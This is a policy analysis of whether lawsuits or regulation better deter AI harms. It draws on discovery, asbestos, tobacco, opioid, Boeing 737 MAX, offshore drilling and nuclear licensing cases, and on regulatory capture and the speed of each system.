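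Federal law required chemical companies to report evidence of substantial risks. The EPA accused DuPont of breaking that law, and the company paid $16.5 million to settle in 2005. The reporting duty had existed for years without bringing the danger of PFOA to light, because DuPont did not comply and nobody at the agency knew what was missing. The EPA did not set a national limit on PFOA in drinking water until 2024.

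The ignition key in some General Motors (GM) cars could slip out of position while the car was moving, which shut off the engine and disabled the airbags. Brooke Melton died in one of these cars in 2010, and her parents sued. Their engineering expert compared ignition switches from different years and found that GM had replaced the part without changing its number. A GM engineer then denied under oath that he had approved the change.

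Officials at the federal car safety agency had considered investigating the airbags in 2007 but saw no clear pattern. GM settled with the Meltons in September 2013 for $5 million, on confidential terms, and did not begin recalling the cars until February 2014. It eventually recalled 2.6 million cars, and its compensation fund linked the switch to 124 deaths.

These cases show that discovery can bring hidden risks to light, but not how often it does. *A Proposal to End Discovery Abuse* (2018) warns that there is very little reliable evidence about discovery, so people tend to judge it by a few memorable examples.

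### The social media trials of 2026

On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury returned a $6 million verdict against Meta and Google, finding them liable for harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The jurors did not find Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, credible when he testified, according to Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial*. A New Mexico jury had ruled against Meta the day before (Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). The Los Angeles judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta appealed in July (Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

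A larger trial, in a case brought by state attorneys general, began in August. Meta ended it in the second week, before Zuckerberg could testify again, by agreeing to pay $17 billion and add safety features such as a cap on children's daily use (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The judge approved the deal but raised concerns about how Meta was handling privilege, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

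As with tobacco, the first disclosure came from an insider. The states began investigating Meta after the *Wall Street Journal* published articles in 2021 based on documents that an employee had copied. *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California* (Bansal, 2026) explains that much of the case concerned what Meta had learned from its own researchers. Another company might therefore decide not to do such research.

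### Do lawsuits make companies look less?

The law professor Wendy Wagner has argued both that lawsuits discourage safety research and that they are sometimes the only way to expose a danger. *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner, 1997) points out that victims must produce scientific evidence that a chemical caused their illness, so a manufacturer that does no research can usually avoid liability, because nobody else is likely to do the research. Wagner reported that more than 80 per cent of chemicals on the market had no toxicity research. The problem is smaller for injuries that appear immediately, or for rare diseases that doctors can trace to one substance.

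*When All Else Fails* (Wagner, 2006) concerns companies that conceal evidence of a product's dangers. Lawsuits may then be the only way to make the product safer. Discovery works well against a company that studied a danger and hid the results, as the tobacco companies and DuPont did, but poorly against one that chose not to study it.

The missing chemical research is only weak evidence that the threat of lawsuits discourages manufacturers from testing. Testing costs money and can hurt sales, so a manufacturer might avoid it even if nobody could sue. Ramakrishnan makes a similar argument about AI developers, also without measuring how much liability reduces testing.

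There is better evidence that companies worry about what their staff write down. In a 2008 presentation, GM told employees to avoid dozens of words in their reports, including "defect" and "safety". In a 2024 antitrust ruling, a federal judge criticised Google for letting internal chats auto-delete after a day and for training employees to avoid leaving damaging evidence. That case concerned antitrust rather than safety, but Google also develops frontier AI.

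In the 1990s about half of US states tried to remove the penalty for investigating, by keeping companies' internal environmental audits out of court or by reducing fines for problems that companies reported. If fear of lawsuits had been the main obstacle to auditing, these laws should have led to many more audits. A 1998 survey by the National Conference of State Legislatures found no clear sign that they did. In an earlier survey by the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, more than 90 per cent of companies that audited themselves said one reason was to find violations before government inspectors did. Inspection may therefore do more to encourage audits than legal protection does.

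Hospitals offer some evidence that openness need not lead to more lawsuits. In 2001 the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when the hospital was at fault. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that the rate of lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient visits. Malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the programme may not explain the whole drop. Admitting an error is also less risky for a hospital than for an AI developer. A medical error usually injures one patient, but thousands of people might sue if a developer admitted a flaw in a widely used model.

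Federal courts also forbid plaintiffs to use later repairs as proof of fault, so that companies do not delay fixing a danger. If a victim sued Anthropic over the 2026 intrusions, the victim could not use the company's new precautions to prove fault. But many courts would still admit its published report on what went wrong, so the rule protects repairs better than investigations. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), California's Supreme Court refused to apply the state's version of the rule to strict products liability, reasoning that large manufacturers would fix a dangerous product anyway to avoid more lawsuits.

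### Laws that require disclosure

A disclosure law can work before anyone is hurt or knows whom to sue. The main options for AI reveal different things.

| Requirement | What outsiders can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Accidents that the developer notices | The legal definition may be too narrow |
| Published safety plans | The precautions that the developer promises | A promise does not prove that the developer keeps it |
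| Whistleblower protection | Dangers that employees know about | Employees may fear for their careers anyway |
| Evaluator access | Test results and internal data | Access is mostly voluntary |

California's SB 53 includes the first three. Developers may remove trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish, but they must say what kind of information they removed and keep the full version for five years. A plaintiff could later request that version in discovery and use it to support a lawsuit.

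SB 53 does not guarantee that developers will look for problems. Anthropic chose to search its old test runs and publish what it found, although this exposed it to lawsuits. This is some evidence against the view that liability always leads companies to avoid learning about risks, but it comes from a developer that markets itself on safety and was under close public scrutiny.

### Outside evaluators in 2026

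For its November review of AI research at Anthropic, METR saw internal data. No plaintiff could have obtained that data by suing, because faster AI research had not injured anyone. Anthropic's redactions prevented other experts from checking much of METR's reasoning. But a lawsuit might not have made that evidence public either, since a judge would probably have protected it as a trade secret.

Access also depends on employees who are willing to talk. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in August. In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were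 not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave few details.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak said the company told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models easy to monitor, and the researchers' letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. The researchers also feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals would discourage other staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

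The public evidence does not show which account is right. A company can have good reasons to punish careless handling of secrets, but vague accusations could frighten employees who speak to evaluators for legitimate reasons. SB 53's whistleblower rules would probably not protect conversations with METR, because they cover reports to the state Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. Lawmakers could add approved evaluators to that list. If the researchers sued over their dismissals, they could use discovery to seek the records of OpenAI's investigation, though the company might argue that some were privileged.

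## Harms that appear late or are spread over many people

Lawsuits work best when a known company injures a known person and the injury appears soon afterwards. AI could cause harms that appear much later, as asbestos and cigarettes did. Those products killed people decades after they were first exposed, when it was too late to change the decisions that had harmed them. AI could also cause harms that fall on so many people, or reach them so indirectly, that nobody has a claim worth bringing.

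### Asbestos

Asbestos is a fire-resistant, fibrous mineral that American shipyards, builders and factories used heavily for much of the twentieth century. Breathing in the fibres can cause asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, as well as lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that usually kills within two years of diagnosis. Symptoms take about 40 years to appear. The main dates come from *Asbestos Injury Compensation* (2011), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, and from a 2005 RAND study.

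| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| By 1900 | Doctors recognise asbestos as a cause of lung disease |
| 1930s | Several major manufacturers know of the danger and hide it from their workers |
| By 1960 | Researchers establish the link with mesothelioma |
| 1970 | Congress passes the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which leads to limits on asbestos at work |
| 1973 | American use of asbestos peaks, and a federal appeals court upholds a verdict against manufacturers for the first time |
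| 1982 | Manville, the leading defendant, files for bankruptcy |
| 1988 | A trust takes over the claims against Manville |
| 1994 | Congress writes this kind of trust into bankruptcy law |
| 2011 | 60 trusts hold about $37 billion |

In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), the court held asbestos manufacturers strictly liable to an insulation worker. Later plaintiffs strengthened their cases with evidence of what the manufacturers had concealed. But many workers missed the deadline for suing. States generally gave victims a year or two, and many courts counted from the first exposure, so the deadline passed long before a worker felt ill.

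Most states later began the time limit for suing when a worker discovered the injury. But a worker whose X-ray showed harmless scarring then had to sue at once or risk losing the right to sue if he later developed cancer. Law firms organised mass screenings and filed hundreds of claims together. By the late 1990s more than 90 per cent of new claims each year were for conditions other than cancer. Some courts set up inactive lists, which held a healthy worker's claim until he became ill, and many states let a worker bring a second suit if he later developed cancer.

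RAND estimated that about 730,000 people had made asbestos claims by the end of 2002, against at least 8,400 companies and other organisations. Of the roughly $70 billion that defendants and insurers had spent, $21 billion went to their own legal costs, $19 billion to the victims' legal costs, and $30 billion, or 42 per cent, to the victims.

Manville's trust shows how hard it is to set aside enough money for a disease that has not yet appeared. The company faced over 16,500 suits when it went bankrupt (Hou 2023, *Limited Liability*). Lederer, the trust's chief financial officer, told the Senate that an expert's central forecast in 1983 was 45,000 claims by 2009 (Lederer 2005, *Recent Developments in Assessing Future Asbestos Claims Under the FAIR Act*). The bankruptcy plan allowed for up to 100,000 and promised to pay them all in full, but more than 100,000 arrived within a year of the trust's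 opening. Lederer also said the expert had warned that the total could exceed 600,000 if people with only slight changes on their X-rays filed claims, which they did.

The trust cut its payments from 100 per cent of a claim's value to 10 per cent in 1990, and to 5 per cent in 2001. It then paid $17,500 on a mesothelioma claim it valued at $350,000, although the victim could also claim from other companies and trusts. The rate was 5.1 per cent in 2019, according to Hou. By 2026 the trust had paid over $5 billion to more than a million people, according to Motley Rice, a law firm that represents victims.

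These payments came too late to prevent most of the harm. American use of asbestos peaked in the year of the *Borel* decision, so most of the dangerous exposure happened before manufacturers had seen a plaintiff win an appeal. A manager in 1950 had little reason to fear a lawsuit. State law generally gave workers fixed benefits instead of the right to sue their employer, and filing deadlines blocked many other claims.

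Delay would weaken deterrence even if every victim were certain to win in court. A company that discounts future costs at 7 per cent a year treats a $1 million bill due in 40 years like one for $67,000 today. At 3 per cent, a rate that a government might use for public projects, the same bill is equivalent to $307,000 today. The managers who make the decision will also have retired before the bill is due.

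Asbestos use fell sharply after 1973. Lawsuits probably contributed, but federal workplace limits took effect in the same years, so their effects are hard to separate. As the original manufacturers went bankrupt, plaintiffs sued companies that had played a much smaller part. RAND warned that this undermines deterrence, since executives have no reason to change their behaviour if they think it will have little effect on what they owe.

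Regulators were also late. Some manufacturers lobbied against stricter workplace rules in the 1950s, and serious federal limits came about 70 years after doctors recognised the disease. The Environmental Protection Agency banned most asbestos products in 1989, but a court overturned most of the ban two years later, and the agency did not ban the last type still in use until 2024. Still, an agency could have limited the dust in the 1930s on the medical evidence alone, whereas a court had to wait for a sick worker who could prove his case. Mesothelioma peaked at about 2,500 cases a year in the early 2000s, three decades after asbestos use peaked and too late for any verdict to prevent those cases.

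Congress considered taking asbestos claims out of the courts. The Congressional Research Service's *Asbestos Litigation* describes a bill that would have paid victims between $25,000 and $1.1 million from a national fund, depending on their disease. The bill never became law. Companies and insurers had struggled to agree on how to share the cost of such a fund, and nobody knew how many more people would fall ill.

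### Tobacco

In the four decades from 1954, smokers filed about 800 cases against cigarette companies, which paid no damages in any of them. Jurors often thought that smokers had chosen to take the risk. The health warnings that Congress had required on cigarette packets since 1966 helped the companies argue this.

From 1994, US states sued tobacco companies to recover what their Medicaid programmes, which cover poor people's health care, had spent on treating smokers. The companies could not argue that a state had chosen to smoke, and the states could use statistics to show how much illness cigarettes caused across the population instead of proving what had caused each patient's cancer. The companies' internal documents also strengthened the states' case.

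In 1998 the four largest tobacco companies settled with 46 states for $206 billion over 25 years (Sloan and Trogdon 2004, *The impact of the master settlement agreement on cigarette consumption*). Earlier settlements with the other four states brought the total to about $250 billion. The companies also agreed to stop advertising on billboards and using cartoon characters in advertisements (*Harmful Marketing*). *Master Settlement Agreement (MSA) Spending and Tobacco Control Efforts* calls the settlement a "much watered-down" version of an earlier deal that the Senate had defeated.

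Viscusi and Hersch found that the payments worked largely like a tax on cigarettes. Each company's share depends on how many cigarettes it sells each year, so the companies could pass the cost on to customers, and they immediately raised wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack. People who smoked after 1998 therefore paid much of the cost of earlier smokers' illnesses.

Sloan and Trogdon concluded that the settlements worked mainly by raising prices. The higher prices reduced smoking, but by less than economists had expected. *The Effect of the 1998 Master Settlement Agreement on Prenatal Smoking* used the records of 10 million births and found that the price rise cut smoking during pregnancy by much less than the 7 to 21 per cent that earlier research had implied. *The Effects of Increases in Cigarette Prices on Cigarette Consumption Among Smokers* (2015) found that smokers over 50 hardly responded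 to higher prices.

Trogdon and Sloan (2006), in *Cigarette Taxes and the Master Settlement Agreement*, found evidence that the lawsuits also contributed to a rise of nearly 90 per cent in average state cigarette taxes between 1998 and 2002. Taxes eventually raised prices more than the settlements did. In Minnesota, which had its own settlement, the price of a pack rose by 76 cents in 1999, according to *The 20-year impact of tobacco price and tobacco control expenditure increases*. Later state and federal tax rises came to $3.87 a pack, about five times as much.

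Much of the decline in smoking came before any of this. About 42 per cent of Americans smoked in 1965. Among adults, the rate was 23.2 per cent in 2000 and 11.5 per cent in 2021, according to *State and Sociodemographic Trends in US Cigarette Smoking With Future Projections*. In the decades when the companies were winning in court, the government published the medical evidence, required warnings and banned cigarette advertising on television and radio. States and cities raised taxes and restricted smoking in public places. But federal regulation was weak too, since the Food and Drug Administration had no clear power over cigarettes until 2009.

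### Why tort law reaches diffuse harms poorly

A harm can be large in total and still leave nobody with a good legal claim. One reason is that judges limit the duty of care when they cannot tell where liability would end. A leak that began in 2015 at a gas storage well near Los Angeles lasted almost four months and drove thousands of people from their homes. Local businesses lost their customers, but California's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that they could not sue in negligence for purely financial losses. Allowing those claims might have led to claims from the businesses' suppliers, and then from the suppliers' suppliers.

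Causation is harder to prove when a disease has several possible causes. Suppose 100 people in a town would develop a certain cancer anyway, and pollution from a factory causes 30 more cases. Nobody can tell which patients got cancer because of the factory. The chance that it caused any one patient's cancer is 30 in 130, or 23 per cent, and a plaintiff needs more than 50 per cent, so the factory pays nothing. If it causes 110 extra cases instead, the chance is 52 per cent, so all 210 patients could win and the factory would pay for 100 cancers it did not cause.

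This is even harder when there are many polluters. Hou gives the example of Chicago, where 800 companies release fine particles into the air. Someone there who develops emphysema, a lung disease, cannot show that the particles caused it, let alone which company released them.

When each victim's loss is too small to justify a lawsuit, a class action lets one person sue on behalf of everyone. If a company wrongly takes $20 from each of ten million people, a single case can seek the whole $200 million. Federal courts allow class actions for damages only if the legal and factual questions that the victims share outweigh those that differ between them.

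In *Amchem v. Windsor* (1997), the Supreme Court rejected a class settlement meant to cover future asbestos claims against about 20 companies because the class members' situations differed too much. They had worked with different products for different periods, and some had cancer while others were healthy. Many did not yet know they had a claim. The Court rejected a similar settlement in *Ortiz v. Fibreboard* (1999), and new claims then surged. Companies can also prevent class actions by their own customers through contracts that require each customer to go to arbitration alone, which the Court allowed in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011).

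### Market shares, public nuisance and state lawsuits

Courts have sometimes relaxed the requirement to prove which defendant caused the harm. Doctors once prescribed DES, a synthetic hormone, to prevent miscarriages, and some of the patients' daughters later developed cancer. About 200 companies had made the drug, and few daughters could find out whose pills their mothers had taken. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court let the daughters sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each company would pay in proportion to its share unless it could prove that it had not made the pills.

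Under market-share liability, if the drug DES did $100 million of harm, a company with a fifth of the market would pay $20 million, which is roughly the harm its own pills caused. This works because every company sold the same drug. Only a minority of states have adopted some version of the rule, and courts have usually refused to apply it to asbestos because some asbestos products are much more dangerous than others.

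Thousands of cities, counties, states and tribes argued that drug companies and pharmacies had created a public nuisance by flooding communities with addictive opioid painkillers. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, such as the use of a road. Under this theory, the governments did not have to trace each overdose to a particular company's product.

The nuisance theory failed in two important appeals. Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson in 2021, holding that nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product. In 2024 Ohio's Supreme Court ruled that state law barred such claims, which undermined a $650 million award against three pharmacy chains. But the companies could not be sure of winning everywhere, and agreed to settlements worth more than $50 billion in total.

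That money can pay for treatment, but it came long after the drugs had spread. Regulators had also failed. In 1995, the Food and Drug Administration approved OxyContin, one of the most widely abused opioids, with a label suggesting that its slow release made abuse less likely.

Lawsuits by state attorneys general have been the most successful of these methods. A state has the money for a long case and can often rely on consumer protection laws that do not require proof of each person's injury. But attorneys general choose cases partly for political reasons, and the money they recover need not go to the victims or to prevention. States have spent only a few per cent of their tobacco money on reducing smoking.

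### Four AI harms

Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that private insurers can cover AI harms with clear victims and measurable losses, such as a chatbot's expensive mistake. Slow, complicated harms spread over whole societies are much harder to insure or litigate. Under current tort law, a developer is unlikely to pay for any of the following four harms, though the reasons differ.

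| Harm | Is there a plaintiff? | Can anyone trace the cause? | Do courts recognise the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud with an unidentified model | Yes | Rarely | Yes against the thief, but doubtful against the developer |
| Damage to elections and public information | Only people whom a falsehood harms directly | Sometimes | Only for personal harms such as defamation |
| Job loss | Yes | Sometimes | No |
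| Pressure on rivals to cut safety | Only after an accident | Not in a way courts would accept | Only against the developer whose model caused the accident |

The victim of a phone fraud knows how much money was lost but usually doesn't know which AI model imitated the caller's voice. Dividing liability by market share, as in *Sindell*, would be a mistake because AI models differ in their safeguards. Suppose AI fraud costs victims $1 billion, and a careful developer has 60 per cent of the market but its models account for only 10 per cent of the fraud. That developer would pay $600 million instead of $100 million, and careless developers would pay too little.

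Regulation can handle these harms better than liability, partly because it need not target the developer. Since October 2024 British banks have had to refund most customers whom fraudsters trick into sending money, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, so both have a reason to stop suspicious payments, and nobody has to identify which AI model, if any, the fraudster used. Rules for developers would help less. A requirement to block voice imitation might stop casual fraudsters, but others could remove the safeguards from a model with published weights.

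**Elections and public information.** A person whom an AI system falsely accuses of a crime may be able to sue for defamation. Tran describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT wrongly linked him to a bribery scandal. But a voter who believed a fake video has no loss that a court can value, and a losing candidate could hardly prove that the video changed the result. Even Weil agrees that liability is unlikely to cover election interference. A state might argue that widespread AI falsehoods are a public nuisance, but the Oklahoma ruling on opioids would be a serious obstacle.

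Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that regulators could make developers take precautions against election interference. Narrow rules can work. In January 2024 a political consultant sent New Hampshire voters automated calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary, and the Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million under rules against faking a caller's number. The constitutional protection of free speech limits broader rules, and in 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI content about elections. Regulation is therefore better than liability at stopping specific tricks, but neither can do much about misleading political material in general.

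**Job loss.** A translator whose employer replaces her with an AI model suffers a serious loss, and the employer may even admit why it let her go. But tort law, for good reason, does not make a company pay for taking work from others through fair competition. Suppose the employer paid her $50,000 a year, the model costs $5,000, and she finds other work at $35,000. She loses $15,000 a year, but the employer saves $45,000, which it may pass on to customers. Making the developer pay her full old salary would block a change whose financial gains exceed her loss.

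A safety regulator is no better placed to help, because the loss comes from the model working well. Taxes and public benefits are better suited, since they can support the translator without anyone proving which model replaced her work. Even these can be hard to design. A federal programme for workers who lost their jobs to imports required officials to decide whether trade was the cause, and Congress let the programme's authority to accept new applicants lapse in 2022.

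If a developer publishes a model's weights and this prompts a rival to rush, people harmed as a result cannot sue the developer for creating that pressure. Weil thinks this may justify regulating models with published weights directly.

Liability can still weaken the race by making it expensive to cut corners. Suppose two developers are competing to release a model, and being first is worth $300 million. Each must decide whether to spend six weeks on safety tests. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning, worth $150 million. If only one skips the tests, it is certain to win. Skipping the tests adds $20 million to a developer's expected damages.

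| | The rival tests | The rival skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Test | $150 million | Nothing |
| Skip the tests | $280 million | $130 million |

Each developer does better by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does. Both therefore skip them and end up with $130 million each, although they would have had $150 million each if both had tested. Liability would stop this only if skipping the tests added more than $150 million to expected damages, which is unlikely if the main danger is an accident too large for the developer to pay for. A rule requiring both to test would leave each $20 million better off. Rules for developers have a clearer advantage over lawsuits here than for the other three harms, provided the regulator can enforce them against every serious competitor, including those abroad.

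## Capture, delay and the advantage of established firms

Regulation works only if the agency is willing to enforce it against powerful companies and can act in time. Critics argue that AI developers would gain influence over their regulator, that its rules would soon be out of date, and that the cost of compliance would keep out new competitors. Lawsuits have some of the same weaknesses.

### What counts as capture

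The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. Licensing rules, for example, let people already in a trade keep newcomers out. A rule that costs 100 million people $1 each may be worth $100 million to one company, so the company will lobby for it much harder than they will lobby against it.

Scholars disagree about how much influence amounts to capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's broad definition, which covers any process by which special interests affect government intervention. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss call it capture only if regulation repeatedly favours the industry over the public and the industry intended this and worked for it. Carpenter has also shown that an agency may approve established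 companies' products faster simply because it knows those companies better.

Companies can influence regulators by lobbying them, offering jobs to their staff, controlling the information they need, or doing inspections on their behalf. The evidence on job offers is mixed. One study found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. Another found that government lawyers who later joined private law firms had generally enforced financial rules more aggressively, perhaps to show off their skills.

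*Law Proofing the Future* argues that AI is especially prone to capture because it changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and officials depend on those companies for expertise. Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts, who worried mainly that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Fifteen mentioned companies' power to set the agenda. The interviews don't measure how often capture happens.

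Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for more direct evidence in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This is evidence against one way companies might capture regulators, which is by overwhelming them with technical material, because company comments should then have cited more evidence than others did. The study did not measure private meetings or whether the comments changed any rules.

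Groups other than AI developers might also capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the incomes of lawyers, health care companies and universities. These groups might press a central regulator, in the name of safety, to protect them from competition.

### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration must certify new American airliners, but for more than 50 years it has delegated some of the work to manufacturers' employees. These employees know the aircraft well, but the manufacturer pays them.

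The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some conditions. To correct this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could automatically push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Faulty readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013, and 79 of 91 by November 2016. Boeing staff planned in 2013 to present MCAS as part of an existing system, because a new one might require more certification work and pilot training. A Boeing employee who was supposed to represent the FAA agreed. Four such employees knew that a test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to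 an MCAS failure in a simulator, with results the pilot called "catastrophic". The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

In March 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful. Hours later, FAA officials who did not know about the redesign let the company remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. In a survey that year of Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, 39 per cent of respondents said they had felt "undue pressure".

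Democratic staff wrote the House report on the 737 MAX accidents, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Much of what the report describes is concealment, which can mislead even an independent regulator. The better evidence of capture is that FAA managers overruled their own experts and sided with Boeing on two other safety questions, the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection.

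Flying can remain safe when regulators delegate certification to manufacturers. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification work on their own aircraft, yet American airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. The FAA meant to delegate well-understood designs and examine new ones itself, but it treated MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX's new flight-control software, as routine. Delegation would be riskier for frontier AI because much less of the technology is well understood.

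The threat of lawsuits did not prevent the crashes either, although Boeing could afford large damages and knew that passengers' families would sue.

### The offshore drilling regulator

Before the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the Minerals Management Service both regulated offshore drilling and collected the government's income from it. A presidential commission found that this gave the agency "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling", as Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* reported.

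The US Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling, had about 55 inspectors for roughly 3,000 facilities in the Gulf of Mexico. In 2010 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that one inspector had checked four of a company's platforms while negotiating for a job there. The agency had first considered requiring drillers to adopt safety management plans in 1991. The industry wanted the plans to stay voluntary, and the government did not make them compulsory until October 2010, six months after the Deepwater Horizon explosion.

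The industry's lobbying and the inspector's job negotiations fit Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, but the desire for revenue came from the government itself. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling also blamed complacency in both industry and government. It recommended giving regulators more technical expertise and more independence from politics.

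The government split the agency into three, separating safety oversight from revenue collection. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, oversight improved for about six years, until the end of the Obama administration. By 2020 the new safety agency's staff were demoralised and distrusted their leaders, according to E&E News' *‘Broken’ Interior agency struggles 10 years after Gulf spill*. The split removed one conflict of interest but could not protect the safety agency from later political leaders.

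The American centre that tests AI models could face a similar conflict. It belongs to the Commerce Department, whose main job is to promote American business, though the department does not collect royalties from AI models.

### Reactor licensing after 1974

The Atomic Energy Commission both regulated and promoted the nuclear industry. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave its safety work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which critics have since accused of being too strict.

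Electricity companies cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978 and then ordered no more for three decades. The energy analyst Charles Komanoff calculated that the real cost of building a reactor rose by 142 per cent between 1971 and 1978, and linked much of the increase to new safety requirements. Some of these arrived during construction, so builders had to redo finished work.

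Regulation was not the only cause. After the 1973 oil crisis, demand for electricity grew much more slowly and interest rates rose, which made large projects harder to justify. Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found that indirect costs, such as supervising workers, accounted for more than half of the increase in construction costs between 1976 and 1987. But safety rules also create work for supervisors, so the finding does not show how much of the increase regulation caused.

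Regulators have a reason to be too strict even when the industry has no influence over them. The public will blame an official who approves a reactor that melts down, but hardly anyone will blame one who delays a safe reactor, even if a coal plant runs instead and its pollution kills people. An AI licensing agency could make the same mistake by delaying a model that would have helped doctors.

### Can companies influence the courts?

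Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that companies would find it harder to influence courts in many states than to influence one central agency. But companies can get legislatures to change tort law. A single state statute binds every court in that state, and Congress can bind the courts of all fifty states.

Since the 1970s, businesses, doctors and insurers have persuaded legislatures to limit lawsuits, in a movement known as tort reform. About half of US states now cap punitive damages. Most have also limited the traditional rule that lets a victim collect full damages from any one of several wrongdoers. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would apply that rule to AI developers. In 1975 California capped damages for pain and suffering in medical malpractice cases at $250,000, and it did not raise the cap until 2023, by which time inflation had reduced its real value by more than 80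 per cent.

Congress has also protected particular industries from liability. A 1994 law bars most claims against makers of small aircraft more than 18 years old, and a 2005 law protects gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products. In Illinois, OpenAI has already supported similar protection for AI developers.

Courts can resist some of these changes. The supreme courts of Illinois and Georgia struck down damage caps in 2010, and Kansas's did so in 2019. But most states elect at least some judges, and companies can spend on those elections. After a jury awarded $50 million against the coal company Massey, its chief executive spent $3 million to help elect a new justice to West Virginia's highest court. The justice then joined a 3–2 majority that overturned the award. In *Caperton v. Massey* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the justice should not have taken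 part. Lawyers who represent injured people also donate to judges' campaigns, so money can influence courts in both directions.

Schwartzstein and Shleifer mention another reason to worry about courts. Damages after an accident can be much larger than a fine for breaking a rule, so a company has more to gain from influencing the court's decision. A developer facing one of Weil's $20 billion awards would have far more reason to spend on judicial elections than one facing a $1 million fine.

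### How long each system takes

AI is improving faster than liability or regulation can usually respond. If the trend that METR measured continues, in two years AI will be able to complete tasks about a hundred times as long as those it can complete now.

| Process | Time taken |
|---|---|
| AI task length doubles | 3.6 months |
| California's SB 53, from introduction to taking effect | About 1 year |
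| *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from the death to the settlement | Almost 2 years |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to the first duties for general-purpose models | 4 years and 3 months |
| Second 737 MAX crash, from the accident to the first jury award | 6 years and 8 months |
| Federal workplace safety standards, 1981–2010 | More than 7 years on average |

The figure for workplace standards comes from the GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), which examined 58 standards that took between 15 months and 19 years to develop and issue.

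The jury in the first 737 MAX trial awarded more than $28 million to the family of Shikha Garg, a United Nations consultant, according to CBS News' *Family of U.N. consultant killed in Boeing 737 Max crash*. A second jury awarded another family $49.5 million in May 2026. Boeing settled most of the other cases confidentially before trial (Fortune, 2026).

Lawsuits can deter a company long before a verdict, because it knows that it may have to pay. At a discount rate of 7 per cent a year, a $1 million award due in six years and eight months is equivalent to paying about $640,000 today. That delay weakens deterrence much less than the 40-year wait of asbestos victims did. Its greater effect is to slow the development of the law, because developers may train several generations of models before a court explains what reasonable care required for the first.

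Negligence law already covers new AI models, while a new rule must first go through the whole rulemaking process. But an agency can act quickly if it already has the necessary power. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash, though more than four months after the first and later than China, the European Union and Canada. A standing power to halt dangerous work would therefore suit AI better than a detailed rule that may be obsolete before it takes effect.

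### Small developers and new competitors

Safety plans and audits cost a small company about as much as a large one. If they cost $10 million a year, a start-up with $20 million in annual revenue would spend half its revenue on compliance. Anthropic would spend less than 0.02 per cent, based on its revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

Licensing can be expensive and slow. NuScale, a company developing small nuclear reactors, says it spent over $500 million and two million hours of work preparing its first design for approval. It applied at the end of 2016 and received certification in January 2023.

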